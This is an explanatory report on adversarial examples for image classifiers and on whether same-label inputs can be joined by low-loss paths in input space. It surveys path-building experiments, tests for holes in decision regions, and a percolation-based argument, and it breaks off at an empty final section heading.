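# Adversarial examples on connected paths in input space

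## What are decision regions, adversarial examples and paths between inputs?

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". An adversarial example is a picture that someone has changed slightly, usually too slightly for a person to see, so that the classifier gets the label wrong. Most research on adversarial examples deals with single pictures, and studies how to produce them and how to make classifiers resist them.

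A smaller body of work studies the shape of the region of pictures to which a classifier gives the same label. Suppose a classifier gives the label "dog" both to an ordinary photograph of a dog and to a doctored photograph of a cat. Researchers ask whether the first picture can turn gradually into the second while the label stays "dog", and what happens to the classifier's confidence in between.

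### Images as points, labels as regions

A digital image is a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, a standard test collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so each picture has 3 × 32 × 32 = 3,072 numbers. If we scale each number to lie between 0 and 1 and treat the list as coordinates, each picture is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, called the input space. For GoogLeNet, a 2014 network trained on the 1,000-class photograph collection ImageNet, pictures measure 224 by 224 pixels and the input space has 150,528 dimensions. Nearly all the points in such a space look like television static rather than photographs.

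For each class the network computes a number, the score (the literature also says "logit"), and the class with the highest score becomes the label. A formula known as softmax turns the scores z into positive numbers that add up to 1:

p_c = exp(z_c) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K))

K is the number of classes, and p_c is the probability that the model gives to class c. This probability may not match how often the model is right. The cross-entropy loss for class c is −log p_c, using the natural logarithm, so a probability near 1 gives a loss near zero. Most of the experiments report this loss.

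| Loss for a class | Probability the model gives that class |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | about 99.9% |
| 0.69 | about 50% |
| 2.3 | about 10% |
| 6 | about 0.25% |
| 6.9 | about 0.1% |

A model that spreads its probability evenly over ten classes has a loss of 2.3 for each class, and over 1,000 classes a loss of 6.9. A class with a loss below 0.69 has more than half the probability, so it must be the label. In a ten-class problem, a class with a loss above 2.3 must have less probability than some other class. Between those two values, the loss alone doesn't determine the label. This range is wider with 1,000 classes, where a class with a loss of 3 has only 5% of the probability but can still be the label if each of the other 999 has less.

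A decision region is the set of all inputs to which a classifier gives the same label. A CIFAR-10 classifier divides its input space into ten decision regions. Two regions meet at a decision boundary, where the scores for their labels are equal. The definition doesn't require a region to be in one piece, so the region for "dog" could in principle consist of many separate pieces.

Often the set of interest is smaller than the whole decision region. The superlevel set of a class contains all inputs for which the model's probability for that class is at least a given threshold. For any threshold above 50%, it lies inside the decision region. Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2025), in *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, define nearly the same set using the loss, as all inputs whose loss for a class is at most a small threshold δ. They call this the class-optimal manifold,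 but this report uses the term "class-optimal set". With δ = 0.001, it is the superlevel set for a probability threshold of about 99.9%.

### Adversarial examples

The term "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took an image, picked a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change that would make the network give that label while keeping every pixel value within its valid range. For the networks they studied, they always found a change that was hard to see. In the examples they printed for AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, the network labelled every altered picture an ostrich.

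Such changes differ from random noise. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to the handwritten digits in the MNIST collection that people could hardly read them, but a network still got about half of them right. Adversarial changes less than a tenth as large reduced the accuracy to zero.

"Slightly" needs a number. One option is to measure the length of the change as an ordinary distance in the input space, as Szegedy and colleagues did. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, instead capped the largest change to any single pixel value at a limit ε:

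‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

Here x is the unmodified source image and x′ is the altered one. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" argues that a sensible classifier should not react to differences smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, because an ordinary 8-bit image file cannot record them. In the paper's best-known demonstration, a limit of 0.007 on the change to each pixel was enough to change GoogLeNet's label. For MNIST the paper allows 0.25, because the digits are almost purely black and white and people read the altered ones without difficulty. The limit is a stand-in for what people notice, so a reasonable value for one dataset can be far too generous for another.

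Attacks are either targeted or untargeted. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a wrong label in advance and lowers the loss for it. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) formulates this as minimising the loss of x′ for the target label, subject to the limit ε and to pixel values between 0 and 1. In an untargeted attack, the attacker raises the loss for the true class and accepts any wrong label that results. A targeted attack can therefore leave the image with a very low loss for one particular wrong class, which an untargeted attack does not require.

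Five attacks come up repeatedly in the experiments on paths and detectors:

- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, moves all pixel values at once by the same small amount, each in the direction that raises the loss.
- The basic iterative method (BIM) replaces FGSM's single step with many smaller ones that stay within the size limit.
- Projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) presents as the stronger, many-step relative of FGSM, usually begins from a random point near the source image.
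- DeepFool moves the image across the nearest decision boundary with as small a change as possible.
- The Carlini–Wagner attack (C&W) trades the size of the change against success at producing a wrong label, and it is slower and harder to defend against.

FGSM is fast because it does not search for the smallest change to an input that causes a misclassification, a weakness that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner point out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016).

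The most common defence is adversarial training, in which developers train the model on correctly labelled adversarial examples so that small perturbations change its prediction less often. Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM examples in training to cut the error rate of one type of MNIST network on such attacks from 89.4% to 17.9%.

### Straight paths and barriers

A path between two inputs is a continuous sequence of points in the input space that begins at one and ends at the other. The simplest is the linear path, the straight line between images A and C:

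x(α) = αA + (1 − α)C, with α running from 0 to 1

At α = 0 the image is C, and at α = 1 it is A. At α = 0.5, every pixel value is the average of the two originals, and the result looks like a double exposure. All these blends are valid images in the sense that their pixel values stay between 0 and 1, and the classifier assigns each one a label, even though hardly any of them resembles something a camera would record.

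To study a path, one measures the loss along it for the class that the model assigns to both endpoints. For the path from the ordinary dog to the doctored cat, this class is "dog", which is wrong for the cat. The loss barrier is the highest loss on the linear path between two inputs that both have low loss for the class. The barrier gap is the loss barrier minus the higher of the two endpoint losses. If the ordinary dog has a loss of 0.001, the doctored cat has a loss of 0.2, and the loss peaks at 1.5 between them, the loss barrier is 1.5 and the barrier gap is 1.3. At the peak, the model still gives "dog" a probability of about 22%, so the predicted label may or may not have changed.

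No one can compute the loss at every point on a line, so Vrabel and colleagues sampled between 250 and 1,000 points per line, depending on the experiment. This sampling can miss a spike between two neighbouring points, so a measured barrier may be lower than the true one but can't be higher.

A path may also bend. If the straight line from A to C crosses a stretch of high loss, two straight segments joined at a third image B′ might avoid it. A path is low-loss, whether straight or bent, if the loss stays below a stated threshold throughout. If that threshold is below 0.69, the label cannot change anywhere along the path.

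### What a straight line reveals about the model

For one kind of classifier nothing ever happens on the line between two inputs with the same label. Take a model with two classes and a single score s(x) = w·x + b, where w holds one weight per pixel value and b is a constant. Mathematicians call such a function affine. A positive score means "dog" and a negative one "cat". Put the linear path into the formula and the score splits up:

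s(αA + (1 − α)C) = αs(A) + (1 − α)s(C)

The constant b is unchanged because α and 1 − α add up to 1. If s(A) and s(C) are both positive, the right-hand side is positive for every α, so every blend of the two pictures is also labelled "dog". In general, the straight line between two inputs on the same side of the boundary contains no point with the other label.

The same argument works for ten classes with affine scores. The classifier predicts "dog" wherever the dog score exceeds each of the other nine, and each of those nine differences is affine. The loss can be written as the logarithm of a sum of exponentials of score differences, so it is convex along the line and never rises above the linear interpolation between its endpoint values. Its maximum is therefore at an endpoint, and the barrier gap is exactly zero.

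So the model's scores cannot be affine if the label changes on the line between two inputs that share a label, or if the barrier gap is above zero. Neural networks can produce non-affine scores because they alternate affine steps with simple nonlinear ones. The converse does not hold, since a nonlinear model can also be flat along a particular line.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples result from linearity rather than nonlinearity. If every pixel value in an affine model's input shifts by ε in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. With thousands of pixel values, shifts too small to see add up to a large change in the score. They trained a logistic regression, a classifier with an affine score, to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% on FGSM versions with ε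 = 0.25.

In that logistic regression, the straight line from an adversarially altered 3 that the model classifies as a 7 to a genuine 7 stays within the region for "7", and the barrier gap is zero. The model is as easy to fool as any other, even though its decision regions are about as simple as they can be. So if a deep network shows a high barrier between a real image and an adversarial one, the existence of adversarial examples alone cannot explain it.

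### Where the idea of connecting paths comes from

Researchers first looked for low-loss paths in weight space rather than input space. A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, often millions of adjustable numbers, and training is a search for weights that give a low loss on the training data. One complete set of weights is a point in weight space, and a well-trained set is called a "mode". Training the same network twice from different random starts produces two modes that lie far apart. Researchers usually pictured them as separate valleys of low loss with high loss between them.

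Two groups challenged that picture independently in 2018. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues, in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, first confirmed that loss is high along the straight line between two trained networks. Halfway between two trained copies of VGG-16, an image-recognition network, the test error on CIFAR-10 rose to 90%, the same as guessing among ten classes. They then gave the line one bend and trained the bend's position to lower the loss along the path. The resulting paths had nearly constant loss. Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues, in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, connected two modes with a chain of intermediate networks and adjusted the chain to lower its loss, using a technique from molecular physics. They concluded that the modes are best seen as points on one connected low-loss surface. The phenomenon became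 known as mode connectivity.

Later work supports the conclusion but weakens the original evidence for it. In *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) ran the Draxler group's program four times, and the highest training loss on the path ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. A trained network of that kind has a loss of about 0.01 and an untrained one about 2.3, so these were not low-loss paths. They also report a bug in the Garipov group's code that had restricted its results to modes close together. Their own method moves one layer of the network at a time. It kept the training loss below 0.1 between independently trained modes on CIFAR-10 for three architectures, including a small transformer, though the loss on test images sometimes rose along the way. It is still a hypothesis that all modes belong to a single connected region.

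Vrabel and colleagues keep the model fixed and vary the input, whereas studies of weight space keep the data fixed and vary the model. In their experiments, a mode is a single image with very low loss for a chosen class, and a path is a series of images, each slightly different from the last. The loss at each point is for one image and one class, rather than an average over a whole dataset as in weight space. A result about paths in weight space therefore proves nothing about paths in input space. Vrabel and colleagues use the term "input space mode connectivity" for their claim that low-loss paths generally join inputs on which the model makes similar predictions.

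## Can any two inputs with the same label be joined by a path?

In the experiments on trained image classifiers described below, researchers found a path for every same-label pair they tried to join. They tested a limited set of pairs and checked the label only at sampled points along each path, so the results support the claim that any two inputs with the same label can be joined, but don't prove it.

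A decision region is connected if every two inputs in it can be joined by a continuous path, of any length or shape, that stays inside the region. One such path shows that two inputs belong to the same piece of the region. Showing that they belong to different pieces would require ruling out every possible path. No search through thousands of dimensions can do that, so the experiments all consist of building paths.

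### Two ways to build a path

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, introduced a method that looks only at labels. It starts from two images with the same label:

1. Take the midpoint, which is the equal blend of the two images.
2. If the classifier gives the midpoint another label, find the smallest change that brings back the wanted label, and apply it.
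3. Draw straight segments from the first image to the midpoint and from the midpoint to the second image, and check the label at sampled points on both.
4. If all the samples have the wanted label, stop. If not, repeat the procedure on each of the two segments.

The repair in step 2 is itself a small targeted attack. The published algorithm sets no limit on the number of rounds. If the two images lay in separate pieces of the region, some segment would always cross the gap, and the algorithm would keep halving segments forever unless the samples missed the gap.

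Vrabel and colleagues work with the loss instead of the label. Their method starts from two images, A and C, that both have a very low loss for the same class:

1. Blend A and C in 1,000 evenly spaced proportions and find the blend with the highest loss, called B.
2. Adjust B's pixel values over 1,024 small steps to lower its loss, allowing only changes at right angles to the line from A to C. The result is B′.
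3. Join A to B′ and B′ to C with straight segments, and measure the loss at 500 points along the new path.
4. If the loss still exceeds 0.001 somewhere, repeat the procedure on each segment.

B can move only at right angles to the line, within a flat set of points called a hyperplane. Without this restriction, B could lower its loss by sliding along the line towards A or C, without removing the barrier. Two penalties also keep B′ close to B and discourage sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. In the GoogLeNet example that Vrabel and colleagues show, B and B′ look nearly identical, and the largest change to a pixel value is between 1% and 5% of the largest value in the image.

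A path that passes this test stays inside the class-optimal set. The method of Fawzi and colleagues only keeps the path inside the larger decision region, where the predicted class may score only slightly higher than the next one.

A two-dimensional example shows how both methods work. Suppose an input is a pair of numbers, and the classifier labels points inside the circle of radius 1 around the origin "cat" and points outside it "dog". Let A be the point (2, 0) and C the point (−2, 0). Both are labeled "dog", but the straight line between them passes through the "cat" region from (1, 0) to (−1, 0).

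Assume that the loss for "dog" is highest at the centre of the disc, so that B = (0, 0). The line from A to C is horizontal, so B can only move up or down. Say it ends at B′ = (0, 1.5). The segment from A to B′ lies on the line x/2 + y/1.5 = 1, whose distance from the origin is

1 / √(1/2² + 1/1.5²) = 1.2

The segment from B′ to C is its mirror image. Both segments stay at least 1.2 from the origin, which is outside the disc, so one bend is enough for the path to avoid the disc.

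The method of Fawzi and colleagues makes the smallest repair it can, so the midpoint ends up just outside the circle, say at (0, 1.05). This is too low, because a path with a single bend on the vertical axis clears the disc only if the bend is higher than 2/√3, or about 1.15. The segments through (0, 1.05) pass within 0.93 of the origin. In the next round, the midpoint of the right-hand segment is (1, 0.525), which is already labelled dog and needs no repair. The segment from there to (0, 1.05) still cuts the disc, so the method moves its midpoint out to about (0.56, 0.89), which clears the right-hand side. After the same repairs on the left, the path has six straight segments and follows the circle closely.

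### What happened when researchers tried it

Fawzi and colleagues ran their method on CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier that closely resembles AlexNet. One image in each pair was always an unmodified photograph from the ImageNet validation set. The other came from one of three sources:

- another unmodified photograph with the same label;
- a photograph with a different label, which a targeted attack had altered until CaffeNet gave it the same label;
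- a random point in the input space, altered in the same way.

They tested 1,000 pairs of each kind and found a path every time. The paths were also close to straight.

The pairs with altered images are more surprising. Two photographs of pumas might lie in the same connected piece of the region because they have a lot in common. An altered photograph of something else shares only the label with them, and altered static doesn't show anything, yet both turned out to lie in the same piece as the real photographs.

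Connected regions can still have complicated shapes. A classifier with affine scores has convex regions, meaning that the straight line between any two points in a region stays inside it. To test for convexity, Fawzi and colleagues mixed validation images with the same label in random proportions. For networks trained on ImageNet, about 80% of mixtures of two images kept the label, but mixtures of five or more usually lost it, so the regions are not convex. The 80% figure counts individual mixtures rather than whole lines. A line leaves the region if any mixture on it does, so the share of lines that stay entirely inside may be lower.

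Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, did count whole lines, though on a much easier problem. They trained a 12-layer network to tell ships from planes in CIFAR-10, after compressing each picture to 200 numbers. Of the straight lines between correctly labelled test-set ships, 89% stayed in the "ship" region. Every ship had such a line to at least 220 others. These lines connected every pair of ships, either directly or through other ships, without any points needing repair.

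A third path-building method gave the same result in a small test. Gu and Borovykh (2023), in *On original and latent space connectivity in deep neural networks*, tested 25 same-class pairs of images on a ResNet50, a 50-layer image network they had adapted to CIFAR-10. A straight line connected 19 of the pairs. For the other six they used the nudged elastic band, a technique from molecular physics that the Draxler group had applied to paths between networks. It treats the path as a string of points connected by springs, and moves the points towards lower loss while the springs keep them spread out. This method found a path for all six pairs after very few rounds of adjustment.

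Gu and Borovykh also looked for paths between the lists of numbers that the network computes internally for each image. In an early layer, 14 of the 25 pairs had a straight path and 11 needed a bent one. In the last layer before the scores, all 25 had a straight path. This last result was almost guaranteed, because only an affine step remains between that layer and the scores.

Vrabel and colleagues used a stricter loss threshold of 0.001. They picked validation photographs on which GoogLeNet had a loss of about 0.0001 or less. In the examples they show, one bend was enough to bring the whole path below the threshold. They report similar results for a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of small patches, and for three smaller networks trained on CIFAR-10. In those examples, the highest loss on the bent path was at least ten times lower than on the straight line. They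 write that they always found a low-loss path between the inputs they tested, but they don't say how many pairs they joined with bent paths. Pairs of a real and an adversarial image took more rounds. Vrabel and colleagues also joined synthetic inputs in an untrained network.

The result was weaker for some newer vision transformers trained with heavy regularisation, meaning techniques that keep a model from fitting its training data too closely. Their lowest loss on any validation image was about 0.05, or a probability of 95%. No path between such images can stay below a loss of 0.001, because its endpoints are already above that. In experiments they describe as non-extensive, Vrabel and colleagues still connected these images at a higher loss, typically with three or more segments. There is therefore some evidence that such paths exist for these models, but hardly any that confidence stays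 near-perfect along them, as it did for GoogLeNet.

### Do the regions have holes?

In the disc example, a path can run from A to C above the disc, through (0, 1.5), or below it, through (0, −1.5). Both paths keep the label "dog", but the upper path can't slide gradually onto the lower one without crossing the disc, where the label is "cat". Together the two paths form a loop around a hole, and no surface made only of "dog" inputs can fill that loop. Mathematicians call a connected region simply connected if every loop in it can shrink to a point without leaving the region or, equivalently, if every loop has a filling in the region.

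Such holes can also exist in higher dimensions. In three dimensions, a loop can slip off a ball but not off an infinitely long rod. A region with thousands of dimensions can have the same kind of hole if an obstacle extends without end in all but two of them.

Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, looked for holes by trying to fill loops. They joined four images with the same label in a ring, using the method of Fawzi and colleagues. They then stretched a patch made of blends of the four images across the ring and checked the label at a grid of points on the patch. If a patch failed this check, they divided it into four smaller patches and moved any new interior corner with the wrong label back into the region, keeping the ring fixed.

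A patch passed if all its grid points had the right label, or if its corners had the right label and differed by no more than half a grey level, measured as a kind of average over all the pixels. (A grey level is one step of brightness in an ordinary image file.) Swaminathan and Akgün divided the patches for at most 14 rounds. They counted the filling as accepted if every patch had passed, and as unresolved if some patch had merely run out of rounds.

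The experiments covered six ImageNet classifiers, including ResNet-50 and two vision transformers, with 1,000 loops each, one for every label. All 6,000 fillings were accepted, and none needed more than 10 rounds. For most loops, the first patch contained points with other labels. The first patch passed without division for 6.5% of loops on DenseNet-121, an older convolutional network, and 41.5% on Swin-T, one of the transformers.

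The same test gave a mixed result for untrained networks. Swaminathan and Akgün trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-100, an image collection with 100 classes, twice from different random starting weights, and tested 1,000 loops on each trained network. The test accepted all 2,000 fillings. For networks with random weights, it accepted 877 of 1,520 (58%) and left the other 643 unresolved. On a typical starting patch, about 82% of the sampled points had the right label in the trained networks, compared with 7% in the untrained ones.

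This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training. One of the untrained networks gave all 10,000 test images the same label, so there was only one region to study. Swaminathan and Akgün therefore subtracted each class's average score over the test images from its score on each image, and used the class with the highest adjusted score as the label. This adjustment creates a new classifier with different regions. Even then, some classes had too few usable images, so the untrained networks contributed fewer loops.

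An unresolved loop may still have a filling. The method starts with one surface and repairs it locally for at most 14 rounds. A valid filling might lie far from that surface or need finer patches than 14 rounds can produce. The 643 unresolved loops could have run around real holes or only around a very ragged boundary, and the experiment doesn't establish which.

To test whether the method would reject a loop that has no filling, Swaminathan and Akgün also built an artificial region with a known hole. The region was a flat ring in two coordinates and unlimited in the other 3,070, for a total of 3,072 dimensions, the same as a CIFAR picture. A loop around the hole has no filling. When the hole had a radius of 12 grey levels, the method correctly left the loop unresolved, with 14,732 patches unfinished. A loop that did not go around the hole passed immediately. Of the hole sizes they tried,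 the method caught those with a radius of half a grey level or more, but wrongly accepted the loop when the radius was a quarter of a grey level or less.

The accepted fillings can also contain errors. Swaminathan and Akgün later checked 8,450 points on two of the Swin-T surfaces. Six had the wrong label, all inside patches that had passed because they were small. When they repeated part of the ImageNet experiment with a limit of an eighth of a grey level, 118 of 121 fillings were accepted, and the method failed to repair a corner in the other three. The results are therefore evidence against large holes around the tested loops, but they do little to rule out tiny ones.

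### Why a slice can show many regions

Other researchers have counted several regions where the path experiments suggest one per class. In *Understanding Nonlinear Implicit Bias via Region Counts in Input Space*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) drew straight lines between random pairs of training images and counted the stretches with a constant label. For a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the average count per line was 1.13 before training and about 3.3 at the end. They also counted regions on flat slices of two to five dimensions, each spanned by a few training images. Networks with fewer regions had a smaller gap between training and test error, with a correlation of 0.98 for each of the three networks in their main experiment.

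An average of 3.3 regions per line indicates less fragmentation than it might seem to, because it counts the regions of all labels. In CIFAR-10, nine out of ten random pairs of images come from different classes. If the network labels both images correctly, the line between them contains at least two regions when their classes differ and at least one when they match. The average must then be at least 1.9, which leaves about 1.4 extra regions per line.

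More importantly, pieces that are separate in a slice may be connected outside it. In the disc example, the horizontal line through A and C is a one-dimensional slice of the plane. On that line the "dog" region has two pieces, one to the right of 1 and one to the left of −1, with cats in between. In the full plane the two pieces are one region, because a path can go around the disc. The same can happen with a two-dimensional slice of a 3,072-dimensional space, where a path can leave the slice in 3,070 other independent directions and come back. Li and colleagues make the same point about a slice through three-dimensional space.

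A path within a slice is also a path in the full space, but two points that are disconnected in a slice may still be joined by a path that leaves it. A high count of separate regions in slices is therefore compatible with one connected region per class. The high count is evidence of how winding the regions are, and it agrees with the finding that mixtures of five or more images usually lose their label.

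### What sampled points cannot prove

All these experiments can miss a thin sliver of another label between two sampled points. A limit on how fast the scores can change would close this gap. Let g(x) be the lead of the wanted class, meaning its score minus the highest other score. Suppose there is a number L, called a Lipschitz constant, such that g never changes by more than L times the distance moved. If the lead is at least m at every sample and neighbouring samples are a distance h apart, then no point between them is more than h/2 from a sample, and its lead is at least

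m − L·h/2

If h is smaller than 2m/L, this is positive and the label cannot change anywhere on the path. In the disc example, we can use the distance from the circle as the lead, so L = 1. On the path through (0, 1.5), the lead never falls below 0.2, so samples less than 0.4 apart are enough. Each segment is 2.5 long, so checking eight evenly spaced points per segment proves that the label stays the same along the whole path.

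Yousefzadeh and O'Leary point out that one can calculate a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast a neural network's output can change, from the sizes of the network's weights and use it to decide how finely to sample a line. For deep networks, the calculation multiplies one bound per layer, and the result can be far larger than any rate of change that occurs, which would require an enormous number of samples. Neither Fawzi and colleagues nor Vrabel and colleagues certified their paths this way, and Swaminathan and Akgün state that their surfaces lack such a guarantee.

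Testing a sample of pairs can also miss disconnected parts of a region. If 0.3% of all pairs of a certain kind had no path, a random sample of 1,000 pairs would still show no failures about one time in twenty. With the 25 pairs of Gu and Borovykh, a failure rate of 11% would go unnoticed about as often, and they say more experiments are needed to settle whether disconnected parts exist. Larger samples would help only with the kinds of input being sampled. Photographs and altered photographs make up a tiny part of the input space, and an experiment that samples only these would miss a small, separate piece of a region that contains neither.

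Some neural networks have disconnected decision regions, so no proof can guarantee a path between same-label inputs in every network. Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein (2018), in *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions*, proved that every decision region is connected in networks that meet three conditions. From the input to the last hidden layer, no layer is wider than the one before it. The weight matrices have full rank, which is almost always true in practice. The activation function is strictly increasing and can output any real number, as with leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers and leaves positive ones unchanged.

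The guarantee fails outside this family. Nguyen and colleagues trained a leaky-ReLU network with two inputs and three hidden units, one more than the theorem allows, and it produced a region in separate pieces. They also built a small network by hand that met all the other conditions but used ordinary ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. One of its two regions was in two pieces. CaffeNet, GoogLeNet and the ResNets all use ordinary ReLU, so the theorem cannot explain why researchers keep finding paths in them.

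## Why do such paths exist?

Vrabel and colleagues suggest that the paths exist because input space has so many dimensions. If they are right, inputs with similar predictions are connected in almost any large network, including an untrained one. Their argument uses percolation theory. The rival explanation is based on network architecture. Theorems show that networks with narrow layers cannot divide inputs with similar predictions into certain kinds of separate pieces.

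### Percolation

If each square in a large grid is coloured black with probability p, independently of the others, the black squares form clusters. Black squares that share a side belong to the same cluster. When p is small, the clusters are small and scattered. Above a critical value of p, about 0.59 for this grid, one huge cluster stretches across the whole grid. On an infinite grid the change is abrupt, with no infinite cluster below the critical value and one above it.

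A square has four neighbours, a cube has six, and a cell in a d-dimensional grid has 2d. More neighbours mean more ways to continue a chain, so the critical value falls as d grows. *High-dimensional asymptotics for percolation of Gaussian free field level sets* (Drewitz and Rodriguez, 2013) cites the known result that this value approaches 1/(2d). For the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 picture, this is about 0.00016, so a huge cluster would form even if only one cell in 5,000 were black.

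### From a network to a grid

Vrabel and colleagues make their conjecture about networks whose weights are still random. Suppose two inputs are chosen without looking at the weights, and the network gives them nearly the same output. Vrabel and colleagues conjecture that the inputs are almost always joined by a path along which the output changes by at most a small amount δ, and that the chance of there being no such path shrinks exponentially as d grows. To keep the argument simple, the network has a single output between 0 and 1, and the loss is the distance between two outputs rather than the cross-entropy.

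The argument has four steps:

1. The network almost certainly has a Lipschitz constant, so a small enough change to the input changes the output by less than δ. Call the length of such a change ε.
2. Divide the input space into cubes with sides of length ε/√d. The longest diagonal of such a cube is ε, so the output hardly varies inside it.
3. Label each cube with the interval that contains its outputs. The intervals run from 0 to δ, from δ/2 to 3δ/2, and so on. They overlap so that two nearly equal outputs don't end up on opposite sides of a border.
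4. Look for a chain of neighbouring cubes with the same label that leads from the first input to the second. Any path through the chain keeps the output within one interval.

Step 4 is a percolation problem in which the "black" cells are the cubes with the right label. Each interval covers a fraction δ of the output range, so p is roughly δ.

To estimate how many of these cubes belong to the huge cluster, let P be the chance that a given one does. A neighbour links it to the cluster if the neighbour has the right label, which has probability p, and itself belongs to the cluster, which has probability P. The cube is left out only if all its neighbours fail to provide a link. With d neighbours, this gives

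1 − P = (1 − pP)^d ≈ exp(−dpP)

Writing q for dp turns this into

P = 1 − exp(−qP)

Physicists call this a mean-field approximation. It ignores closed loops in the grid, so it treats the routes through different neighbours as unrelated. The approximation becomes more accurate as d grows.

Here q is the average number of neighbours with the right label. If q is at most 1, chains of cubes tend to die out, and the only solution is P = 0. If q is above 1, there is also a positive solution, which rises quickly as q increases. Two inputs both need to be in the huge cluster, which has probability P² if their chances are independent.

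| q | Chance that one cube is in the huge cluster | Chance that two cubes both are |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 3.07 (d = 3,072, p = 0.001) | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

For large q, the chance of being left out is about exp(−q), or exp(−pd), which explains the exponential in the conjecture. With the same p and GoogLeNet's 150,528 input dimensions, the chance is about one in 10^65. The equation is conservative because it counts only d neighbours, while a cube has 2d.

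### The cubes are not independent

This calculation assumes that each cube's label is drawn independently. Vrabel and colleagues call that assumption unrealistic, and for this reason describe their argument as a proof sketch. In their own construction, the centres of neighbouring cubes are ε/√d apart, so the output changes by at most about δ/√d from one to the next. In 3,072 dimensions, this is less than 2% of the width of an interval. Neighbouring cubes therefore nearly always share a label, whereas with independent labels and p = 0.001, a neighbour would match only one time in a thousand.

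Vrabel and colleagues expect the correlation between nearby outputs to help their argument, because it tends to be positive. Positive correlation does make any single route through the grid more likely to be open, meaning black all the way. But percolation requires at least one open route among many, and correlation can make the routes fail together. For example, if two routes are each open half the time, at least one is open 75% of the time when they are independent, but only 50% of the time when they always open and close together.

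In simulations, correlation between neighbours can make a huge cluster easier or harder to form. Dianati and Lin (2013), in *Positive association and global connectivity in dependent percolation*, added positive correlation between neighbours on a two-dimensional square grid without changing the overall density. When the cells were open or closed, the critical value fell from 0.593 to 0.555, so a huge cluster formed more easily. When the links between cells were open or closed instead, it rose from 0.5 to 0.514. On a triangular grid of cells, the critical value stays at exactly 1/2 with or without correlation, according to *Percolation with long-range correlated disorder* (2013). The cubes in the conjecture correspond to cells, the case in which Dianati and Lin found that correlation helped, but a two-dimensional grid with weak correlations is a poor guide to 3,072 dimensions with very strong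 ones.

Drewitz and Rodriguez proved a theorem about high dimensions, but it doesn't carry over to the network's grid. They studied the Gaussian free field, a random landscape in which each grid point has a height and nearby heights are correlated. They coloured the points above a certain height black and proved that the critical density behaves like 1/d^(1+o(1)), where d is the number of dimensions and o(1) vanishes as d grows. This is roughly the same as for independent cells. However, as d grows, their landscape approaches an independent one, whereas neighbouring cubes in the network's grid become more alike.

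Strong agreement between neighbours may also make no difference. If we group the cubes into blocks 100 cubes long in every direction and draw one random label for each block, 99% of neighbouring pairs of cubes are in the same block and therefore agree. But the blocks connect to each other exactly as single cubes did before, so the critical value of p is unchanged. Whether such paths exist depends on how the output varies over distances much longer than a cube, which the proof sketch doesn't analyse.

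The value of p is uncertain too. The sketch requires each interval to have a probability of roughly δ, apart from some rare intervals it excludes. In an untrained network, inputs with a cross-entropy loss below 0.001 may be much rarer than δ. Vrabel and colleagues had to search for them by optimisation, which suggests that random inputs hardly ever have a loss that low. If fewer than about one in 6,000 inputs do, the equation predicts no huge cluster in 3,072 dimensions, even counting all 2d neighbours.

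The conjecture also applies only to pairs of inputs chosen without looking at the weights. An attacker uses the weights, or at least the network's responses, to decide how to change the picture. So even a full proof would not cover adversarial examples.

### Networks before and during training

Vrabel and colleagues tested the idea on an untrained ResNet18 with CIFAR-sized inputs. Photographs have no special status for an untrained network, so they started from random noise and adjusted it until the loss for a chosen class fell below 0.0005. To make the two inputs in each pair look different, they penalised sharp differences between neighbouring pixels in one of them. In the pair they show, the straight line between the inputs had a loss barrier. Two rounds of their path-building method produced a path of four straight segments on which the loss stayed below 0.001. They note on their conference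 poster that untrained networks often need extra rounds.

This result supports the view that connectivity doesn't depend on training, but it comes from one small network and inputs that Vrabel and colleagues optimised against its weights. The same search on an untrained GoogLeNet never reached a low enough loss, which they suspect was due to the high input dimension. They therefore had no two endpoints to connect, so the failure isn't evidence against the conjecture, but they couldn't test it in the higher-dimensional of the two input spaces, where it should hold best. Swaminathan and Akgün's loop-filling test was also less conclusive for untrained networks.

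Vrabel and colleagues followed a ResNet18 through its first 30 batches and then its first 30 epochs to see what training changes. (A batch is the small group of images used for one weight update, and an epoch is one pass through all the training images.) At each stage they made five new pairs of synthetic inputs per class and measured the loss along the straight line between the two inputs in each pair. The average barrier fell early in training and then levelled off, while the differences between pairs grew. They think several competing effects are probably involved, and they caution that barrier height also depends on the losses of the inputs.

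### Why the paths are nearly straight

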